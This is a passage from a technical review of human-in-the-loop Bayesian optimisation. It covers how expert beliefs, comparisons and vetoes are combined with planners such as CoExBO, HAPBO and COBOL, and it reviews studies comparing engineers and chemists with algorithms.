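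1. The program draws many random functions from the Gaussian process, without looking at the results so far.
2. It keeps or discards each function according to how well it fits the expert's belief. If the chemist is certain that the best yield is below 80%, the program discards every function that rises above 80%.
3. It adjusts the remaining functions to the measured results.
4. It computes the acquisition function by averaging over them.

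If $\rho(f)$ is the plausibility that the expert's belief gives to a function $f$, and $\mathcal D$ stands for the results so far, the new model is

$$p(f\mid\mathcal D,\rho)\propto\rho(f)\,p(f\mid\mathcal D).$$

The formula has no equivalent of $\beta/n$, so the belief doesn't fade on a schedule. It loses influence only where measurements contradict it, and keeps its full force far from any measurement. The program filters the functions before adjusting them to the data, so the data can still move a function's peak out of the region the expert favoured.

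This flexibility requires more computation. The remaining functions no longer follow a normal distribution, so the program has to estimate expected improvement by simulation instead of using the closed formula. The estimate is harder when the belief is very specific, because few random functions satisfy it. Hvarfner and colleagues report that ColaBO speeds up the search substantially when the belief is accurate and performs about as well as an ordinary planner when the belief is misleading.

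### Promising regions and corrections

An expert who can't supply a distribution may still be able to name a promising region. Cisse, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2023) call such a statement a hypothesis in *HypBO*. It can be as simple as a range for each variable, such as 70 to 90 °C with 2% to 3% catalyst. The algorithm evaluates several hypotheses at once, prunes them as results arrive, and uses them to seed a search of the whole design space.

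Chemists who disagree can therefore each submit a region without settling the argument first. Cisse and colleagues report that the search converged faster even with weak hypotheses and recovered from poor ones. They suggest that later versions could give some hypotheses more weight at the start, based on the experimenter's background or confidence.

All these methods collect the expert's belief before the campaign starts. *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation* (Arun Kumar A V and colleagues, 2022) collects it during the campaign. The expert can change the planner's current recommendation or mark regions of the design space as good or bad, based on the results so far. This suits people who find it easier to criticise a concrete proposal than to state a belief in the abstract. But to correct a recommendation, the expert has to supply exact settings.

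Adachi and colleagues object that the method relies on people choosing better than the planner, in which case the laboratory wouldn't need a planner. This is slightly overstated, since a chemist might recognise an occasional bad recommendation without being able to run the whole search. Their objection that the method has no worst-case guarantee is stronger.

### Why ask for comparisons?

Comparing two experiments takes less work than any of the methods above. People are also poor at absolute judgements. A rating of 7 out of 10 in the first week may not mean the same as a 7 in the fourth, because the person has seen other results in between. A comparison avoids this problem because the person judges both options at once. Adachi and colleagues add that chemists can often tell which of two materials is better by considering properties that the planner's variables leave out.

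Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses only comparisons. In each round, the person says which of two options is better, and the algorithm infers a hidden rating for every option. This is useful when no instrument can measure the objective. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the best prompt for a language model, where a person can say which of two prompts works better but can't realistically score each one.

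Kristiadi and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to link ratings to answers. In this formula, only the difference between two ratings matters. Adding 10 to every rating doesn't change the predicted answers, so comparisons can show which option is best but not how good it is.

Comparisons also reveal very little about the size of the gap between two options that are far apart. If two ratings differ by 5, the formula predicts the answer with 99.3% confidence. If they differ by 8, the confidence is 99.97%. It would take a great many answers to distinguish the two cases. Comparisons between options with similar ratings are much more informative about the size of the gap.

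Earlier guarantees for preferential Bayesian optimisation suffered badly from this effect. Kayal and colleagues measure it by a constant $\kappa_{\mathrm{BT}}$, which is the reciprocal of how steeply the predicted probability rises with the difference in ratings, taken where the rise is slowest. If ratings run from −5 to 5, $\kappa_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is more than 22,000, compared with 4 for two equal options. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they compare an earlier bound on the regret over $T$ comparisons with their own:

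$$\gamma_T\,\kappa_{\mathrm{BT}}^{2}\sqrt{T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\gamma_T\,T},$$

where $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain, as in the regret bound for ordinary planners. For some common kernels $\gamma_T$ can grow faster than $\sqrt T$, and the earlier bound then promises no improvement at all over time.

In each stage, the new algorithm requests comparisons of the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, then discards options that are unlikely to be the best. As the campaign goes on, it therefore compares only close contenders, and the bound no longer depends on $\kappa_{\mathrm{BT}}$.

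Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of numerical scores needed, which is surprisingly good for such simple feedback. But "the same order" could mean several times as many, and the proof assumes that a person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with ratings that never change.

### Combining comparisons with measurements

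In most laboratories an instrument can measure the objective, so comparisons only have to supplement the results. Adachi and colleagues designed CoExBO for this situation. It works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the expert sees 100 randomly chosen pairs of experiments and says which of each pair is more likely to be the best setting.
2. A second Gaussian process learns from the answers and scores each experiment by how strongly the expert would prefer it to other experiments on average.
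3. The program converts that score into the units of the objective and merges it with the surrogate model's prediction.
4. The planner proposes two experiments. One has the highest upper confidence bound under the ordinary surrogate model, and the other has the highest under the merged model.
5. The expert picks one, the laboratory runs it, and the program updates both models.

The merged prediction is a weighted average. Let $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ be the surrogate model's mean and standard deviation for an experiment, and $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ the values from the expert's answers after conversion. In round $t$,

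$$\mu=w\,\mu_e+(1-w)\,\mu_f,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2+\lambda t^2\sigma_f^2}.$$

The constant $\lambda$, which Adachi and colleagues set at 0.01, determines how quickly the expert's influence fades.

For condition B, the surrogate model predicted 66 ± 5%. If the chemist's answers translate into 60 ± 5%, the merged prediction is 63.0% in the first round and, if neither estimate changes, 64.0% in the tenth and 65.5% in the thirtieth. If the chemist's answers were so inconsistent that they translated into 60 ± 15%, the merged prediction would start at 65.4%. πBO does not adjust for an unreliable belief in this way.

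The merged uncertainty is harder to defend. In the first round it drops from 5 points to 3.5, and its formula uses only the two standard deviations, not the two means. If the chemist's answers had translated into 30 ± 5%, the uncertainty would have dropped just as much, even though such a large disagreement should reduce confidence. The damage is limited because the expert's influence fades, and Adachi and colleagues base a no-harm guarantee on this fading.

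#### The battery study

Four battery researchers used CoExBO to look for the electrolyte with the highest ionic conductivity. They could vary the concentration of a lithium salt and two solvent ratios. In one task the ingredients were well known, and in the other an acetate solvent made the mixture unfamiliar to all four. CoExBO beat eight alternatives, including πBO, manual search and the 2022 correction method. The best version also explained its candidates to the researchers, but the version without explanations still sped up the search.

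Adachi and colleagues fitted a curve to published measurements and added random noise to its values, rather than making any electrolytes. Conductivity therefore depended only on the three variables the planner already had, so the study couldn't test one of the main reasons for asking chemists, which is that they may know about properties the variables leave out.

The expert's choice also matters less as the campaign goes on, because the two candidates are nearly the same experiment once the merged model has moved close to the ordinary one.

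### From batteries to fusion

CoExBO's tests began with 10 initial experiments, which would be far too many for some laboratories. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a fuel pellet until atomic nuclei fuse, and a facility typically fires 5 to 10 shots a day on only a few days a year. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, adapted CoExBO to start from a single shot. Their version, HL-MBO, differs in three ways:

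- A neural network that has already learned from related problems replaces the Gaussian process as the surrogate model, so it can make useful predictions almost immediately.
- Experts first name promising regions, as in HypBO, and then compare pairs only from those regions. The planner can still propose experiments anywhere.
- Expected improvement replaces the upper confidence bound.

The second change responded to experts who disliked labelling many random pairs. With it, two fusion physicists compared 100 pairs in about an hour. Two experts then chose between the planner's two candidates in each round, adjusting five features of the laser pulse to raise the energy yield. HL-MBO reached the optimum in 4 shots, compared with 9 for the other methods.

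All the shots took place in a physics simulator. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues changed the simulator's equation of state between the training problems and the test problem to imitate the mismatch between simulation and reality. This is a sensible precaution, but a real facility could differ from the simulator in ways nobody anticipated.

Some of the improvement also came from the pretrained neural network rather than from the physicists. When Luna Gutierrez and colleagues gave CoExBO the network, it improved, though not enough to match HL-MBO. On the five other problems, they used simulated experts, whose promising region always contained the true optimum. Few real experts are that reliable, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what the method can gain from advice.

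### What a forced choice leaves out

CoExBO and HL-MBO both require the expert to choose one of two options. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026; written in 2022) notes that a person may instead be indifferent or have no opinion. Of the nine optimisation methods it surveyed, one could represent indifference and none could represent a missing opinion.

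A chemist asked to compare two catalysts may expect them to work equally well, which is a prediction that a model could use, or may have no prediction because they have never worked with either. If the program requires a choice, the chemist has to guess in both cases, and the model treats the guess as a real preference.

Ou and colleagues compared six interfaces in an online experiment and analysed responses from 360 people. Some participants adjusted the colours of photographs, and others guided a program that summarised news articles. The interfaces ranged from a single rating slider to ranked lists, and all of them let people answer "I don't know". On the summarising task, people who had to rank the options without ties answered "I don't know" more often than people who could declare a tie. Some of them may therefore have considered the options equally good but had no way to say so.

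Ou and colleagues recommend a ranked list that allows ties and lets people show how far apart the options are, or a simple choice between two options when speed matters most. Participants declared the most ties with the ranked list.

The case for the ranked list is stronger for photographs than for text. On the text task, it had no statistically significant advantage over the other two ranking designs in the ratings that the optimiser learned. The ranking optimisers discarded ties and "I don't know" answers, so the experiment can't show how much a planner would gain by using them. The participants were members of the public judging texts and pictures, whereas a chemist has to predict the result of an experiment.

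Comparisons can also go out of date. Ou and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that people may change their goal partway through a campaign. A chemist might at first prefer recipes with the highest expected yield, then favour cheaper ones after seeing the price of a solvent. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes one fixed rating per experiment, so a model built on it treats the change as random inconsistency and keeps giving weight to the old answers.

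In CoExBO, measured yields would eventually outweigh both sets of answers. This helps if the laboratory still wants yield, but it would also override the chemist's new concern about cost. Preferential Bayesian optimisation has no measurements to use instead, so the program would have to prompt the chemist to say whether the goal has changed.

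## What happens when the expert is wrong?

A chemist who wrongly marks down the best experiment can keep a planner on the second-best for the rest of the campaign. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, prove this with an example that has only two possible experiments. In their method, an expert describes a belief in plain words, a language model translates it into a fixed vocabulary, and a program turns the result into a number $\pi(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every experiment. The planner then multiplies each acquisition score by

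$$M(x)=(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\pi(x),$$

where $\alpha$, the trust in the belief, lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and stays fixed throughout the campaign.

Suppose the better experiment has a true value of 1 and the other 0.9. The expert gives the better one $\pi=0$ and the other $\pi=1$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The multiplier then halves the better experiment's score in every round and leaves the other's unchanged. After enough runs of each, the upper confidence bounds are close to 1 and 0.9, so the planner compares 0.5 with 0.9 and picks the worse experiment. The better one is chosen only when its bound reaches about 1.8. This happens occasionally, because $\kappa$ rises slowly during the campaign, but the number of such rounds grows only with the logarithm of the campaign's length. The laboratory loses 0.1 in every other round, so the cumulative regret keeps growing at about that rate. More data can't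 correct the mistake, because the planner's estimates are already right and it applies the penalty afterwards.

The planner still tries the better experiment eventually, so a laboratory that wants one good recipe may not mind the delay. Giroux and colleagues accept the fixed penalty because they expect campaigns of 8 to 30 experiments, which people judge by the best result found. However, their proof doesn't show that a planner with noisy measurements would then recommend the right experiment.

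The result for expected improvement is more reassuring when measurements have no noise. The upper limit on the gap between the best result found and the best possible shrinks at the usual rate, but is larger by a factor of up to $1/(1-\alpha\beta_\star)$, where $\beta_\star$ is how far $\pi$ falls short of 1 at the true optimum. The cap of 0.9 on $\alpha$ keeps this factor at 10 or below. Only the expert's belief about the true optimum affects the limit, so the expert can be very wrong about every other experiment without changing it.

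A factor of 10 is still a lot in a campaign of 20 experiments. Giroux and colleagues tested deliberately misleading beliefs on 40 machine-learning tuning problems. HAPBO started badly, then recovered better than all but one of the rival methods given the same misleading description. The researchers concede that a bad belief can still make HAPBO perform worse than an ordinary planner when the budget is small.

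### Trust that fades with time

The simplest remedy is to shrink the penalty over the campaign. If $\alpha$ is $0.5/t$ in round $t$, the multiplier on the better experiment is 0.5 in the first round, 0.75 in the second and 0.9 in the fifth. From the sixth round, a planner with accurate estimates of both experiments would choose the better one. Giroux and colleagues prove that if trust falls at least as fast as a constant divided by $t$, the extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, no matter how wrong the belief is.

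The exponent $\beta/n$ in πBO and the term $\lambda t^2$ in CoExBO both reduce the expert's influence over time. In CoExBO, this reduction can be too slow for a laboratory with few runs. If the expert's answers are so consistent that $\sigma_e$ is close to zero, the weight on the expert is about $1/(1+\lambda t^2)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, that is 99% in the first round, 50% in the tenth and 10% in the thirtieth. A confident expert with a wrong theory could therefore dominate a campaign of ten experiments throughout.

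Luna Gutierrez and colleagues kept this rule in their method for fusion experiments. They credit the no-harm guarantee to CoExBO and say their version preserves the "intended no-harm behavior", which is a weaker claim than a proof.

Decay rules also don't depend on the results, so an expert who has been right in every round loses influence on the same schedule as one who has always been wrong. The methods that follow are meant to distinguish the two.

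### A control model without the expert

One way to check whether the expert is helping is to maintain a second model without the expert's input. A V, Shilton and colleagues (2024) do this in *Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties*, for experts who reason about properties that nobody measures. Their example is a spacecraft shield made of two plates. The expert compares images of two damaged shields and judges which shield's first plate shattered the debris better and which shield's second plate absorbed the fragments better.

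A separate Gaussian process turns the comparisons for each property into ratings. The main surrogate model uses these ratings as extra inputs, while the control model uses only the design variables. In each round, the program chooses the next experiment using the model with the higher predictive likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the observed results.

The further the control model's predictions are from the expert-informed model's, the faster the comparison exposes a mistake. Suppose the control model predicts a yield of 66 ± 5% for condition B, the expert-informed model predicts 60 ± 5%, and the reaction gives 65%. That result is only 1.6 times as likely under the control model as under the expert-informed one. Three similar results would raise the ratio to about 4 to 1, which is still modest evidence. A control model can therefore reveal a large error quickly, but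 a moderate one may go unnoticed for the first several rounds, when the expert has the most influence.

A V and colleagues also reduce the influence of a property wherever the expert's comparisons leave its rating uncertain. This protects the search from vague advice, but not from an expert who is consistent and wrong, so the control model is still necessary.

### Learning how far to trust a source

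Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski (2026), in *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback*, train a neural network called FICBO to estimate an adviser's reliability from the results. They generate many artificial optimisation problems and give each one a flawed adviser. Some advisers lack information about certain variables, some give weight to factors that don't matter, and many are also noisy or biased. FICBO learns to choose good experiments under all these conditions. In a new campaign it receives the list of candidates, the adviser's rating of each and the results so far, and nobody has to specify how much to trust the adviser.

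The most revealing test involved the design of an aircraft wing section. The goal was a high ratio of lift to drag, but the adviser rated designs by lift alone. This is a sensible rule of thumb until the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, where drag rises sharply. Blumer and colleagues measured cumulative regret over 30 rounds, on a scale where 30 means no improvement at all on the starting designs:

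| How the planner used the lift ratings | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|
| FICBO (two versions, trained on different kinds of flawed adviser) | 3.6 and 4.3 |
| Fixed schedule in the style of πBO (two versions) | 7.8 and 8.2 |
| Ignored them and picked at random | 12.7 |
| Followed them exactly | 24.2 |

Following a partly correct rule was much worse than picking at random. FICBO's top five candidates overlapped with the adviser's at first, but the overlap almost disappeared within a few rounds. When the adviser was a less accurate simulation of the right quantity, the overlap stayed nearly complete, so the network had not simply learned to discount all advice.

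It had learned to recognise particular kinds of error, though. When Blumer and colleagues trained it on advisers whose ratings came from the full objective, its regret on the wing problem rose to 24.6, no better than obeying the adviser. They also identify a difficult case, where advice varies smoothly across the design space but ranks the candidates wrongly. An expert with a coherent but mistaken theory might give such advice. All the advisers in these tests were simulators or other stand-ins, and none revised its ratings during the campaign, as a person might.

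### COBOL step by step

*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) presents COBOL, an algorithm that uses the surrogate model's predictions and uncertainties in each round to set how far it follows the expert. It doesn't need a library of flawed advisers, and the expert only has to accept or reject a single proposed experiment.

COBOL models those answers with a hidden function $g(x)$. The probability that the expert rejects experiment $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, so a positive $g$ means that rejection is more likely than acceptance. The program doesn't settle on one estimate of $g$. It computes the whole range of values that fit the answers so far, from $g_{\mathrm{low}}(x)$ to $g_{\mathrm{high}}(x)$. For an objective that the laboratory wants to maximise, each round runs as follows:

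1. The program finds the *advised candidate*, the experiment with the highest value of $\mathrm{UCB}(x)-\lambda\,g_{\mathrm{low}}(x)$. The weight $\lambda$ rises after rounds in which even $g_{\mathrm{low}}$ pointed to a rejection, and falls after the others.
2. It finds the *unadvised candidate*, the experiment with the highest $\mathrm{UCB}(x)$, as an ordinary planner would.
3. It applies a plausibility test. The advised candidate's upper confidence bound must be at least as high as the best lower confidence bound in the design space. If it isn't, some other experiment is almost certainly better.
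4. It applies an uncertainty test. The standard deviation at the unadvised candidate must be no more than $\eta$ times the standard deviation at the advised one. Xu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 3.
5. If either test fails, the laboratory runs the unadvised candidate, and nobody consults the expert.
6. If both tests pass, the program looks at the gap between $g_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{high}}$ at the advised candidate. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, it asks the expert. Otherwise, the laboratory runs the candidate without asking.
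7. If the expert accepts, the laboratory runs the candidate. If the expert rejects it, the laboratory runs nothing in that round, and the program updates its model of the expert and goes back to step 1.

The planner adjusts its trust in the expert mainly through the uncertainty test. Each run in a region the expert likes reduces the uncertainty there, while the uncertainty elsewhere stays high. Eventually the ratio exceeds $\eta$ and the planner has to search another region. An expert who favours a poor region can therefore keep the search there only for a while. The plausibility test can move the search away sooner, once the results show that the region can't contain the best experiment.

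### What the two guarantees promise

Xu and colleagues prove two results, each of which holds with high probability. The no-harm guarantee limits the cumulative regret over $N$ experiments to the order of

$$\gamma_N\sqrt{N},$$

where $\gamma_N$ is the maximum information gain, as before. This is the same long-run rate as for the planner without advice. The expert's belief $g$ doesn't appear in the limit, which holds even if the expert is trying to sabotage the search.

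The handover guarantee limits how many questions the program asks the expert. For common kernels, the share of rounds in which the program consults the expert shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This limit also prevents a hostile expert from stalling the campaign by rejecting everything.

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The true function and the expert's belief both fit the kernels the program uses, with a limit on how strongly they can vary.
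- Measurement errors are random and independent, and extreme errors are rare.
- The expert's answers follow the formula above, with a belief that never changes.

The regret limit follows from the two tests and the model of the objective, so it doesn't depend on the third assumption, but the handover guarantee does.

Both results describe long-run behavior, so a campaign can still go worse with the expert even if the rate is "no worse". Xu and colleagues put the extra factor in the regret bound at $(2+\eta)/4$, or 1.25 when $\eta$ is 3, although the steps of their proof seem to allow a factor of up to 5. If average regret falls with the square root of the number of runs, even a factor of 1.25 means that 47 runs may be needed to guarantee what 30 would guarantee without the expert.

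The handover limit, which bounds the total number of questions to the expert over $T$ rounds, is looser still. For three variables and the squared exponential kernel, it grows as $(\log T)^{12}$. Leaving out constants, it averages less than one question per round only after about $10^{20}$ rounds. The practical evidence that COBOL stops querying the expert comes from its tests, where the number of questions levelled off on most of the mathematical test functions. On one function with five variables, COBOL was still querying the expert when the test ended.

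There is no matching proof that a good expert speeds up the search. Xu and colleagues argue that an algorithm probably can't guarantee both this speedup and protection against a wrong expert, because guaranteeing the speedup requires assuming in advance that the expert is right.

### When battery experts were worse than chance

Xu and colleagues tested COBOL with four lithium-ion battery researchers with postdoctoral-level knowledge. Each of the four tasks was to find the electrolyte that conducts ions best. As in the CoExBO study, the results were simulated using functions fitted to published measurements. The battery researchers labelled 50 random recipes for each task before seeing any results. Xu and colleagues then used a model fitted to those labels, instead of the researchers themselves, to answer COBOL's queries. The battery researchers also picked experiments without a planner's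 help, which gave a direct measure of how good their knowledge was.

Two tasks involved familiar chemistry. One used a standard liquid electrolyte, and the other replaced one of its solvents with methyl acetate. None of the four experts had worked with methyl acetate, but they reasoned from its molecular shape that conductivity would peak at a salt concentration of about 1.5 moles per litre. The true peak was 1.35. COBOL did better than every alternative on both tasks. On the methyl acetate task, even the experts' unaided choices beat the ordinary planner.

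On the other two tasks, which used newer materials, the experts' own choices did worse than random ones. One material was a polymer filled with ceramic nanoparticles that conduct lithium ions. The experts expected conductivity to rise steadily with the amount of ceramic and to peak at a medium particle size, because very small particles tend to clump. In the data, conductivity rose steadily as the particles got smaller and peaked at a medium amount of ceramic. The experts were right that clumping mattered, but it limited the useful amount of ceramic rather than the particle size, because thorough milling had kept the small particles apart. For the other material, an ionic liquid, most experts expected steady trends where the data had peaks.

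Planners that relied heavily on the experts struggled on both of the newer materials, while COBOL gradually matched the ordinary planner. CoExBO was among those that struggled, even though it also has a no-harm proof (for discrete design spaces). That proof applies to the long run, and these campaigns lasted about 40 experiments.

Another problem with the 2022 correction method was that an expert with a mistaken theory steps in more often when the planner is on the right track. COBOL stopped querying the expert partway through.

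This is good evidence that sincere, qualified experts can slow a search, and that COBOL limits the damage. It is weaker evidence about how people and COBOL would work together, because the labels dated from before the campaign. A researcher who saw the first few nanoparticle results might have dropped the wrong theory. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's knowledge can change, and they tried making the program forget old answers. In a simulation of an expert who improves over time, this helped slightly at first but greatly increased the number of questions.

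### Why COBOL can't enforce a veto

In COBOL, a rejection is evidence about how promising an experiment is, and later evidence can outweigh it. The three reaction conditions from earlier show how this could go wrong. With $\kappa=2$, condition B scores highest, and it is both the advised and the unadvised candidate before the chemist has expressed any view. The program presents B to the chemist, who rejects it as a fire hazard.

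Suppose this rejection makes A the advised candidate in the next round. The uncertainty test passes, because B's standard deviation of 5 points is less than three times A's 2 points. The chemist accepts A, the laboratory runs it, and it gives 70% as predicted. With a measurement error of 2 points, A's standard deviation falls to 1.4 points. B's is now more than three times as large, so the test fails and the laboratory runs the unadvised candidate, B, without asking the chemist.

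This would be the right outcome if the chemist had merely thought B unpromising. Xu and colleagues intend it: they write that COBOL doesn't treat human belief as "a constraint that must be satisfied", because experts can be unreliable.

The rule for asking questions is also unsuitable as a safety check, because it depends on how predictable the expert's answer is, not on what the answer would be. If the program predicts with near certainty that the expert would reject the advised candidate, it doesn't ask, and the candidate can run anyway. The expected rejection only raises $\lambda$ for later rounds. A change in the laboratory doesn't prompt a question either. If a fume hood fails halfway through the campaign, experiments that the expert used to accept may have become dangerous, but the program still treats the expert's answers as predictable.

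Adjusting the settings can't fix all of these weaknesses, because a no-harm guarantee conflicts with a binding veto. If an expert refuses the best experiment and the planner must obey, the campaign loses at least the difference between the best and second-best experiments in every round. This is the two-experiment example with a multiplier of 0 instead of 0.5. A planner can guarantee the ordinary rate of regret, whatever the expert says, only if it can run experiments the expert has refused.

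Xu and colleagues also describe a variant for experts the laboratory already trusts. It chooses only from experiments that the expert might plausibly accept, so it has a better regret bound if the expert is right but no protection if the expert is wrong. Even this variant doesn't give the expert a veto, because it relies on an estimate of the expert's opinion and stops consulting the expert once that estimate is precise.

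A laboratory can still combine COBOL with binding vetoes if experts mark each refusal as either "unpromising" or "unsafe". COBOL would treat "unpromising" as a rejection and weigh it against the results. The laboratory would remove "unsafe" experiments from the design space before COBOL computes either candidate. The no-harm guarantee would then apply to the remaining experiments, and the laboratory would knowingly accept that a mistaken veto could rule out a good one. A person or a separate safety model would still have to check new proposals, including those that COBOL would run without expert input.

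## Do people make the search faster or cheaper?

A no-harm guarantee limits the harm a wrong expert can do to a campaign, but it doesn't ensure that a good expert will save time or money. Experiments on whether experts help have had mixed results. Small trials of BO-Muse and of the varied short list favoured the people who took part, while the battery researchers in the COBOL study chose worse than chance on two of four tasks. The best-known comparisons of people with planners date from 2019 to 2023, and a few more have appeared since. In the most detailed comparison, an engineer and an algorithm together reached the target for half of what the engineer spent alone, provided the engineer stopped at the right moment.

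### The etching game

Chipmakers use plasma to etch tiny holes into silicon wafers, and engineers still find the right machine settings largely by trial and error. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) turns one etching step into a game. The player submits a recipe of 11 settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature, and a simulator returns six measurements of the resulting hole and a picture of its cross-section. The goal is to find a recipe that brings all six measurements within tolerance, at the lowest total cost. Each recipe costs $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes adds $1,000 for running the machine.

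Guessing is hopeless. When Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes, about 0.003% met the target, which is roughly one recipe.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also played, for comparison. The engineers ordered about four recipes per batch and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes. They improved quickly at first, then slowed near the target, where they struggled to get every measurement right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best of them finished for $105,000, which became the benchmark.

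The engineers were compared with three Bayesian optimisation algorithms that had no prior knowledge of etching. One used a Gaussian process and a lower confidence bound, the counterpart of the upper confidence bound for minimising an objective. The other two used different surrogate models with expected improvement. Each algorithm started with 32 random recipes and then chose one recipe at a time. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run that reached $105,000 without meeting the target. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. The researchers let one unsuccessful run continue past the limit, and it met the target at $739,000.

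The pricing put the algorithms at some disadvantage. A recipe costs $2,000 in a batch of one and $1,250 in a batch of four. The 32 random recipes cost at least $33,000, so an algorithm could choose at most 36 more before its run ended. A planner that proposed several recipes per batch might have won more often, though the $739,000 run suggests pricing wasn't the main problem.

### Engineer first, algorithm last

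Kanarik and colleagues then had the engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it. They cut the winning engineer's record at five points, A to E, and gave each algorithm the results up to that point instead of the random recipes. The engineer also narrowed the range of settings the algorithm could search, but made no decisions after the handover. The table shows how often each algorithm finished for less than $105,000, including what the engineer had already spent.

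| Algorithm | No human help | Handover at A, the earliest point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate model | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

Even with the engineer's help, a handover at A was more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. Costs fell with later handovers up to point C, where the Gaussian process planner reached a median total of $52,000, and then rose again. Slides from Lam Research, the equipment maker where the team works, show the success rate rising from 42% to 99% with a better-timed handover.

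The total cost, meaning the engineer's spending plus whatever the algorithm needs to finish, forms a V when plotted against the amount of data from the engineer. One more batch of four recipes from the engineer costs $5,000, so it pays for itself only if it saves the algorithm at least three recipes at $2,000 each. Early batches easily did so, because they led to a promising region that the algorithm would have taken a long time to find. By point C the engineer had reached the slow stage, and further batches cost as much as before but helped the algorithm little.

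Engineers may find it hard to stay out after the handover. The algorithms changed many settings at once without giving reasons, and some of the recipes they ran looked like a waste of a wafer. Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers will have to resist intervening, with no guarantee that the algorithm will succeed. Explanations might help. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) describes an online study in which 213 people worked on cooking tasks with Bayesian optimisation, and its title is the main finding. That finding doesn't show whether an explanation would stop a process engineer from intervening.

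### How far the result carries

The game covers one process, and no real wafer was etched. The simulator reproduces known trends, but *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the abstract of a 2024 American Physical Society talk, calls the environment "not precisely predictive". All nine authors work for Lam Research, and the simulator is proprietary, so the game is hard for outsiders to repeat.

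The $105,000 benchmark is also a single run by the best of six engineers, so it may partly reflect luck. Each algorithm had 100 attempts, which makes its median much more stable than the benchmark. Kanarik and colleagues also found the V-shaped pattern with other engineers and algorithms, although the savings differed.

A more practical difficulty is that they identified point C afterwards, by comparing 1,500 simulated runs, whereas a laboratory has only one campaign and has to guess when to hand over. Kanarik and colleagues list how to choose the handover point as an open problem and expect it to depend on noise, tolerances, batch size and the number of settings. One recent approach lets control pass back and forth. UChicago PME's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* describes software from Jie Xu's team that monitors an autonomous search and prompts the researchers when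 the search's performance declines.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the engineer's experiments and how much from the narrowed search range. Within that range, 0.27% of random recipes met the target, about 90 times the share in the full range. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing there would have beaten the engineer 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best unaided algorithm did in the full range. They call the narrowed range preferable rather than essential. But if narrowing the range accounts for much of the saving, an engineer could set the limits before the first run and skip some of the expensive batches.

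### When the planner doesn't need a head start

Chemists had lost a similar game two years earlier, in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021). Players looked for the best conditions for a palladium-catalysed reaction by choosing a base, a ligand (a molecule that binds to the palladium and changes its behaviour), a solvent, a concentration and a temperature. The researchers had already measured the yields of the 1,728 possible combinations in the laboratory, so players received real results at once. Each player could run up to 20 batches of five experiments, using only personal knowledge and the results so far.

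Fifty chemists and engineers from industry and universities played, and 28 of them came within 1% of the highest yield. The planner reached the highest yield in all 50 of its runs, each from a different random start. The players' first batch was better than random selection, but from the fifth batch on, the planner was ahead on average.

Most players stopped before using all 20 batches, which complicates the comparison. Shields and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the players' performance by assuming that those who stopped would never have improved, and an upper limit by assuming that their next batch would have given a 100% yield. The planner clearly beat the lower limit and was statistically indistinguishable from the upper one. Since nobody would have improved that reliably, the planner's advantage over this group looks real.

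Starting the planner with the chemists' first choices instead of random ones made little difference. The first batch was better, but the two versions performed similarly after that, with significant differences only in batches 8 and 9.

The two games differ mainly in how hard it is to find a good experiment by chance. In the chemistry game, three of the 1,728 combinations gave a full yield, so 100 random picks would include at least one of them about 16% of the time. In the etching game, random guessing had less than a 0.2% chance of beating the engineer. People had already narrowed the chemistry planner's search considerably by choosing a few sensible options for each ingredient. Shields and colleagues had also tuned their planner on data from six related reactions, so it started with more relevant information than the etching algorithms did.

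Habit also seems to have hindered the chemists. All three of the best combinations used an unconventional ligand, which the planner found quickly. Shields and colleagues suggest that people may favour ligands they know from related reactions.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a review, describes a smaller contest over a single variable, synthesis temperature. People needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best value in a model of the process, and a planner with well-chosen settings needed ten. The review suggests that planners' advantage will grow with more variables, because intuition is less reliable when there are many. But in the etching game, which had 11 variables, people did better than the planners, at least until somebody had found the right region.

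### Teams that learn a better map

Sometimes chemists want to know where a reaction works at all, and the best single recipe is less important. Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*, studied the conditions under which a very large molybdenum-based molecule forms crystals. Their algorithm was a classifier, which predicts "crystal" or "no crystal" for each mixture, and it chose experiments to improve those predictions. In the team version, each round ran as follows:

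1. The algorithm listed 20 experiments.
2. A chemist picked 10 of them.
3. A robot carried them out, and the algorithm updated its model.

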